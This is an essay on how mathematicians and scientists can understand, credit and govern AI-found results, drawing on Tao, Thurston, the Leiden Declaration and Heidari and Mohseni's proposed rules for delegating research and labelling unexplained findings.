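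But nearly all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. They mostly hoped a proof would give them new ideas about primes, and a bare confirmation gives them none. If the answer had been a surprise, the answer alone would have taught them much more.

The word could also affect whether people keep working on the problem. William Thurston, a Fields medalist, described a case in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of interesting work remained, but his papers had proved the results without conveying the thinking behind them, so newcomers found the subject hard to enter and saw little credit left to win. An AI system could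 drive people away from many fields at once in the same way.

Thurston concluded that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people understand and think about mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are a means to that end.

### Credit for finding the right proof

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) builds on Thurston's view. Terence Tao, also a Fields Medallist, divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. The first stage used to lead to the others, because solving a hard problem usually required a new technique, and people who learned the technique taught it and wrote textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore reward whoever solved a problem first and expect the other stages to mostly follow. AI can do the first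 stage without the others, so Tao wants to shift credit from solving a problem first toward explaining, refereeing and reworking results.

He considers the last stage the most valuable because it gives a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives an example. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula can solve equations of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. Few people read his proof now. Évariste Galois soon found a way to tell which equations have such a formula by describing the symmetries among their solutions. His ideas became fundamental to algebra. If mathematicians had stopped once Abel settled the question, they would have missed the more useful discovery.

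A polished AI explanation may be less helpful than it seems. When a person writes a proof, the difficult parts tend to show, perhaps through an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. A text that presents routine and difficult steps equally smoothly can be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Only people who try to learn from the AI-written guides to the Riemann proof can say whether the guides have this problem.

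Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that people should treat a proof nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has checked it. By this rule, Alpöge should not have published yet. But releasing the Lean files early did a lot of good, because other people mapped the argument and Anthropic's team shortened it within a week. The rule makes more sense for journals and prizes than for sharing files, because withholding a checked proof until someone understands it would keep it from the people most likely to explain it.

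The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics came out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it in 2026. Tao quotes several of its 23 recommendations, which say that mathematicians should disclose the tools they use, find and credit the earlier work a machine drew on, and make reviewing easier, for instance by supplying formal proofs where they can. They also say that credit and responsibility should stay with people. De Toffoli and Duede report that many people think AI companies have ignored these norms. Alpöge did supply a formal proof and disclosed that he had used Claude. Taking full responsibility for the argument is harder because he is still learning it, although the Lean check removes the usual worry that it might be wrong.

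According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), another Fields Medallist, Martin Hairer, recommends that mathematicians who use AI trace its sources, try hard to find faults in its output and rewrite it in their own words. Mathematicians who rewrite an argument this way quickly discover which steps they cannot explain.

Tao expects the later stages to remain slow and human, because authors and their tools cannot make a community accept a result. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, whose essay *Mathematics of the Future* McBurnett describes, expect AI to help much more. They imagine agents that distil a huge library of machine-found mathematics into a form that suits people, with mathematicians interpreting it. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then. The rapid shortening of the Riemann proof supports their view, because simplifying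 a first proof is part of finding the right one. But a simpler proof helps the field only when people learn and use it, which agents cannot do for them.

### Maps, matrices and an earlier result about zeta

Computers first settled a famous mathematical question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough for any flat map if countries that share a border must have different colours. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. That map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, they could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour none of its neighbours has.

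Appel and Haken made a list of nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ruled out each arrangement in a similar way, which took about 1,200 hours, so the smallest five-colour map cannot exist. Twenty years later, another team reduced the list to 633 arrangements.

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was, and that their unhappiness had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

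A student can learn the strategy of the four-colour proof in an afternoon. The computer checks a list of similar cases, and reading them all would probably add little insight. People now have an outline of the Riemann proof too, but they cannot yet explain the part that contains the new ideas. Alpöge and Claude's proof therefore leaves more to understand than Appel and Haken's did, and people would gain more from understanding it.

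People have absorbed some of the AI results of 2026 much faster. In October OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Doubling the side lengths of two very large square matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8 with this method, compared with about 5.2 with the best earlier method and 8 with the method students learn. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since proved the result again. Proving a result again is better evidence of understanding than rerunning a computer check because someone has to reconstruct the argument, although these researchers may have had help from AI.

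Anthropic reports that, before the full proof, a research version of Claude was asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper, confirmed the result and wrote a concise version of the proof for experts. The full proof still needs roughly the same work on a much larger scale.

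### Whether people could understand every machine result

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that matter for justifying its result. This opacity can disappear as people learn more, unless it is *essential*, meaning that the person could never know all those elements, given the kind of being she is.

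The Riemann proof was opaque to everyone on 20 November, but nothing suggests that it was essentially opaque. One person could have read even the original 17 million lines in a career. A proof five times as long would have taken one person about 68 years, which is unrealistic, although a group might have divided it up. Humphreys's standard is also stricter than understanding requires. A mathematician can understand the four-colour theorem fairly well without knowing the details of every case.

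A theorem with no short formal proof can still have an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Logicians can construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system shorter than a trillion trillion symbols". If a shorter proof existed, the system would have proved something false, so if the system proves only true things, the sentence is true. A person can follow that argument in a minute, but it reasons about the system from outside. The system can also prove the sentence by checking every shorter candidate and showing that none works, but that proof must be at least a trillion trillion symbols long, which is too long for anyone to read.

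A theorem with a very long machine proof may still have a short explanation. A better concept may make one possible, as Galois's symmetries did for equations, but such a concept may not always exist. The trillionth decimal digit of pi may have no explanation except the calculation that produces it, and some theorems that people care about could be similar. People usually won't be able to tell whether an explanation they could grasp doesn't exist or just hasn't been found, so the sensible default is to keep looking when the result matters.

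Ted Chiang's short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as a journal editorial. In the story, enhanced "metahumans" have become so much better at science that ordinary researchers have published nothing original for 25 years. Instead, they study translations of metahuman work and take apart metahuman inventions to see how they function. The editorial defends this work because it adds to human knowledge, and humans may notice uses that the metahumans, who do not share human concerns, have overlooked.

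Mathematicians trying to decipher the Riemann proof are doing something similar, but they have two advantages. They can ask Claude to shorten the argument, write a guide or explain a step again, whereas Chiang's scientists must rely on poor translations. The proof also consists largely of human mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In the terms Schut and colleagues used for chess, people and machines share most of the knowledge in the proof, but it also contains some ideas that people have yet to learn. Future proofs may have less in common with what people know if AI systems start building on theories that only they have developed.

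Attention is a more immediate limit. The Riemann hypothesis attracted more than a hundred volunteers and filled a lecture theatre. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, according to Torres, most of them from a single prompt. McBurnett downloaded all its formal proofs and checked them for consistency, "not that I understood any of them". If explaining each result took three experts two months, the whole set would take about 190 years of expert time. Better AI explanations could greatly reduce this, but somebody would still have to study them. Many of these results may stay unexplained because nobody gets round to them.

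## Deciding what to delegate and recording what is understood

If people cannot study every result that AI produces, they have to decide which research tasks to keep doing themselves and which unexplained results deserve their attention. Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for handing research tasks to AI, and rules for keeping track of results that nobody can yet explain. The test is:

- *Human understanding*: researchers may hand a task to AI only if people in their field will still be able to explain the results, defend them and argue against them without AI's help, and will keep the skills this takes.
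- *Human direction*: accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The test applies even when AI does a task better than any person, because it concerns what people can still do afterwards.

### One project from start to finish

Suppose young oysters are dying in an estuary and a marine laboratory wants to find out why. An AI system reads the literature and ranks 60 possible causes. The test allows this, but the oyster farmers and the funding agency set the priorities, and a named researcher chooses the question. She picks the AI's fourth-ranked cause, copper from the paint on boat hulls, and must be able to explain her choice. She also has to read the studies her argument depends on. Heidari and Mohseni would have her list these as "core references", separately from the "skimmed references" she only consulted, perhaps with AI's help.

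The AI then suggests raising oyster larvae in 40 tanks with different copper levels and temperatures. The team may adopt this design once they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits the problem. They should know, for instance, why each temperature needs some tanks without added copper. A doctoral student should look for a method herself before seeing the AI's suggestion, because the search teaches her about the problem.

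How much of the experiment AI can do depends on which parts of the work give people understanding. An experienced biologist learns little from counting dead larvae in photographs, so AI can count them. If the team were living among the farmers to study how they cope, AI could not replace the researchers without changing the study, because the research method depends on their relationship with the farmers. The student counts larvae by hand until her supervisor judges her competent, since trainees who hand work to AI too early may never learn to do it.

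AI can do the most when the team is checking its own results. It can rerun the analysis and correct a mislabelled graph without anyone studying the correction. But if it finds that someone swapped the labels on two tanks, and fixing this changes the result, the researchers have to understand what went wrong and why the fix is right. Otherwise they can no longer defend their conclusion.

The larvae turn out to die only when copper levels are high and the water is warm. The researchers should write down their own interpretation before asking for the AI's, because a suggested answer can sway even experts. The researchers make the final judgment about the science, and the farmers, boat owners and local council decide whether to ban the paint.

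The authors work out their argument first and can then use AI to polish the paper, as long as they can defend every claim it adds. This especially helps researchers in countries where English is not the main language. At the journal, AI can check the statistics, code and references, but a human reviewer known to the editor must understand the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. Another laboratory could use AI to repeat the experiment.

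Heidari and Mohseni offer these practices as defaults that each field can adapt. The test protects the skills of a whole community, but individual laboratories decide what to delegate. If 50 laboratories each stop counting larvae by hand because they assume the other 49 will continue, the skill disappears even though no single decision seemed to threaten it. Requiring every laboratory to teach its students to count by hand would mostly prevent this.

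### Answering for the work

If journals instead made rules about when researchers may use AI, the rules would mainly restrict the people honest enough to follow them. Nobody else can see whether the oyster researcher formed her interpretation before consulting the AI, or whether she used her own judgment when she picked the question it had ranked first.

Heidari and Mohseni would therefore test whether she can explain and defend the work without AI, on existing occasions such as examinations, job talks, grant panels and replies to reviewers. She could lie about when she consulted the AI and never get caught, but if she falsely claims to understand the result, she may be caught as soon as someone asks why the larvae survived in cool water. They reserve rules about AI use for courses, examinations and supervised training, where a teacher can see what students do.

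Written replies to reviewers are a poor test of what authors understand, because AI can write those too. Live questions work better but take time, so a journal might question only a random sample of authors. If it published 500 papers a year and held a half-hour interview on one in ten, the interviews would take 25 hours a year, plus preparation.

This standard allows some use of AI, as Heidari and Mohseni's own paper shows. Heidari wrote the thesis, the recommendations and the first draft without AI, but she discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test and drafted several later passages. The standard allows this if they can defend the test themselves. Heidari had presented the paper to colleagues and revised it in response to their questions.

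### Rules for findings nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni call a claim a *verified finding* once it has passed checks that the field accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. It becomes an *understood finding* when people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose four rules for managing the gap:

- *Labelling*: authors who report an AI-found result state whether anyone can explain why it holds.
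- *Dependence*: authors disclose when their argument relies on a finding that nobody understands.
- *Building understanding*: funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions credit it as research.
- *Priority*: researchers start with the findings that would do the most expensive or lasting damage if they turned out to be wrong, that support many other results, or that affect what people should pursue.

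A mistake in OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts shows why it matters which proofs depend on others. The company published 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. According to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report, one proof used +1 where its own conventions required −1. Correcting the sign removed a condition that the proof needed. Two other manuscripts relied on the same construction, so they failed too. OpenAI could identify the affected manuscripts within its own collection. If outside authors had already built on the faulty proof without disclosing it, nobody would have known which of their papers to recheck.

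The release also suggests that two categories are too few. Only about 42% of its main results came with Lean material, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean proof may still contain errors, so readers need to know which results nobody has properly verified. A yes-or-no label for understanding is also crude. Number theorists can already explain parts of the Riemann proof, so listing the steps that nobody can explain would be more useful than labelling the whole proof "not understood".

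### Whether people can keep up

In a hypothetical field, AI produces 100 verified findings in the first year, and its annual output doubles every year. People understand all 100 findings in the first year. The table compares what happens if they continue to understand 100 findings a year with what happens if that number grows by half each year.

| After year | Total verified | Understood, at 100 a year | Understood, if the rate grows by half each year |
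|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) |
| 3 | 700 | 300 (43%) | 475 (68%) |
| 5 | 3,100 | 500 (16%) | 1,319 (43%) |
| 10 | 102,300 | 1,000 (1%) | 11,333 (11%) |

Even if the amount people can absorb grows quickly, the share of findings they understand keeps falling unless absorption grows as fast as discovery. A field cannot double its number of experts every year, so most of the improvement would have to come from making each finding easier to learn. This is the case for using AI to explain results as well as discover them.

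Better explanations would help people keep up for only a limited time if discovery kept doubling every year. If AI cut the time to learn a finding from a month to a day, people could absorb about 30 times as many findings, but five years of doubling would cancel that gain.

The priority rule helps more than the overall percentages suggest, but it only delays the problem. Suppose one finding in ten is important, and people always study those first. If they can understand 100 findings a year, then after five years they would understand 250 of the 310 important findings, or 81%, but only 16% of all findings. A year later, they would understand 56% of the important ones.

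Counting findings one by one probably exaggerates the gap, because one idea can explain many results. EconoTimes reports that the 719 manuscripts remaining in OpenAI's collection form 372 families of related results. A mathematician who understands the main idea behind a family may find its papers much easier to understand.

### When speed matters more than understanding

Doctors can use a treatment that has passed clinical trials before anyone understands how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni's rules need no exception for this. Their "urgent-need track" goes further and lets researchers skip the work of understanding during the research itself. During a deadly epidemic, for example, AI might design, run and interpret thousands of laboratory tests in a week without anyone following its reasoning.

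Heidari and Mohseni would allow this under four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide on it democratically, the suspension must be public, and the results must get priority for later study. People also keep control of the goals.

A democratic decision could take too long during an epidemic. A parliament could deal with this by agreeing in advance what counts as an emergency and which agency may declare one. Keeping people in control of the goals is harder if AI interprets all the evidence. Officials could still decide who gets a vaccine first, but they would be relying on the AI's account of what the vaccine does. The urgent-need track is therefore safest when the research goes through an independent test, such as a clinical trial, before anyone uses it.

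### Other ways to divide the work

In *AI and authorship* (2026), Columbia University epidemiologist Charles Branas and Bruce Levine of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school write that people should provide the original research question and make the final judgment of the evidence. They argue that science corrects itself through many independent efforts, and that investigators who rely on similar AI systems will produce results less independent of each other.

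They sort tasks into two lists. AI is allowed to generate hypotheses, find gaps in the literature, help select methods, write code and analyse data. It is not allowed to come up with the initial idea, seed the research question, judge the quality of data or formulate the final conclusions. Researchers can apply these lists more easily than Heidari and Mohseni's test, but some tasks could belong on either list. If an AI system reports that nobody has studied copper and oyster larvae in warm water, an editor would struggle to say whether it found a gap or seeded a question.

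The lists are also stricter than Heidari and Mohseni's test in that the oyster researcher could not take her initial question from the AI's ranking, but looser in that they would not require her student to learn to count larvae. Branas and Levine also argue that machines mostly recycle the knowledge they trained on, an argument that becomes less persuasive as AI makes more discoveries. Their concern about independence should stay relevant longer, since even excellent systems could share a blind spot.

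Jimenez and colleagues write that "we should embrace this shift" to AI scientists "rather than resist it". They borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase "adjacent possible" for ideas within reach of existing knowledge, and expect AI to explore these far faster than people can. They would have people explore the ideas beyond that reach.

The conditions Jimenez and colleagues propose mostly concern the institutions around AI. A paper could come with a machine-readable record of what AI did and a program that lets others rerun the analysis. A person would have to authorise any physical experiment started by an AI system, and the laboratory would log the decision. Funders would support unusual methods and independent attempts to repeat results, so that laboratories using the same models did not all adopt the same approach. Jimenez and colleagues also worry that false results could enter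 the literature and then become training data for the next models.

In the oyster project, these safeguards would let another laboratory rerun the AI's analysis and perhaps find an error, but they would not ensure that anyone could explain why warm water makes copper deadlier. Jimenez and colleagues say that understanding remains a human responsibility, and they fear that people will stop acquiring expertise. They therefore share much of Heidari and Mohseni's aim, but they propose no rule to stop a laboratory from delegating a task when the skill is about to disappear.

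Others would automate research wherever possible. Ryan Briggs, of the University of Guelph, comes close to the reasoning behind this view in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*. He assumes that research aims to produce socially useful knowledge, and expects human time to move to tasks that AI cannot make much cheaper. If usefulness is the only aim, a student who spends months counting larvae is wasting time, because automating the count could help the farmers sooner.

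This argument is good when failures do little harm and are easy to see. If the harbour bans the paint and the oysters keep dying, the council can lift the ban. But Briggs also expects judging results, and paying attention to them, to become the bottlenecks. Unless people let AI make the choice too, whoever chooses between two conflicting AI studies of the estuary will need some of the skills that full automation would remove.

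### What institutions have adopted

Some mathematics journals have rules that cover part of what Heidari and Mohseni want. Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require authors to declare AI use. If AI contributed an idea or a proof, authors should describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper, and they must take full responsibility for correctness. The London Mathematical Society's journals also require authors to declare AI's part in generating ideas, performing calculations, and constructing or verifying proofs. Neither rule requires authors to be able to explain the proof, so a mathematician could take responsibility for the correctness of a Lean-checked proof without understanding its main idea.

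Other proposals also focus on responsibility. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that AI agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) describes a proposal by scholars and journal editors to tie authorship to accountability. IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility* describes Robert Braun's CRediT-AI framework, in which authors specify where AI shaped their contributions. These measures show whom to blame for a mistake, but a person can accept blame for work she does not understand.

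The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rule about understanding, suggesting that mathematical organisations might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce. More than 4,400 people have signed it, but it is voluntary. No journal, funder or university appears to have adopted Heidari and Mohseni's labels, which they proposed only in October.

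### Enforcement and rivalry

Jimenez and colleagues consider current disclosure rules impossible to enforce. Branas and Levine cite a 2026 study by He and Bu, which concluded that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing. Visible carelessness is easier to punish. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, bans authors for a year if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check an AI's output. After the ban, they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. This penalty fits Heidari and Mohseni's approach because it depends on what is in the paper, not on what authors did in private.

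Human review may be the hardest proposal to maintain. *Hostages* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, argues that humans cannot feasibly referee AI-written papers without AI. Heidari and Mohseni would leave mechanical checks to AI and limit how many papers each author may submit. Tao likewise accepts AI as a filter but not as a replacement for human referees. Limiting submissions would protect reviewers' time, though it could leave good results unpublished.

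Competition between laboratories adds to the pressure. Suppose one laboratory lets AI do all its oyster research and publishes in March, while another trains its students along the way and publishes in September. If universities hire by counting papers, the second laboratory's students will be at a disadvantage. Heidari and Mohseni would have universities judge researchers on a few works they choose themselves, and judge supervisors by what their former students go on to do. Review articles and textbooks would earn more credit. Funders would ask applicants for an AI-use plan explaining how the team will keep understanding its work.

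These reforms would do little to constrain other countries. A government that handed whole research programmes to AI might get results years sooner, and its rivals would be tempted to follow. Labelling could survive such a race because it requires almost no resources, but training people in skills that AI already has would be an obvious cut. A government could also keep its results secret, which would prevent outsiders from labelling or studying them. And in a long race, every government could claim that the stakes were exceptional and keep using the urgent-need track. Heidari and Mohseni's conditions include no time limit, and adding one would make it harder to prolong the use of that track.

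### Companies outside the academic system

Heidari and Mohseni address researchers and the institutions that train, fund and evaluate them, but concede that good behaviour by these groups will not be enough. AI companies do not need a journal's approval to announce a result. The Leiden Declaration notes that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* notes that individuals and companies can follow some of the declaration's recommendations on their own, such as disclosing AI use, but regulating the industry requires large-scale organisation or government action.

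OpenAI has taken some voluntary steps. On 21 September, it announced an independent group to advise on reviewing and communicating AI results (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). By then, its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Two weeks later, OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts. By Heidari and Mohseni's standard, it helped people understand the results by publishing them openly with machine-checkable proofs, but hindered understanding by publishing them faster than people could examine them.

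On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. This was the most substantial step toward paying for understanding. Researchers will apply for support to study AI-assisted results, hold workshops and develop standards for review. OpenAI pledged $5 million and will also provide AI tools and computing. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude, according to 凤凰网. The foundation oversees the awards, which should give the companies less influence over which results people study. Some mathematicians still object to the burden. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

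Explaining OpenAI's October release alone would cost nearly twice the whole fund. Even if each family of results took three experts only two months, the work would cost about $28 million, assuming $150,000 a year for each expert.
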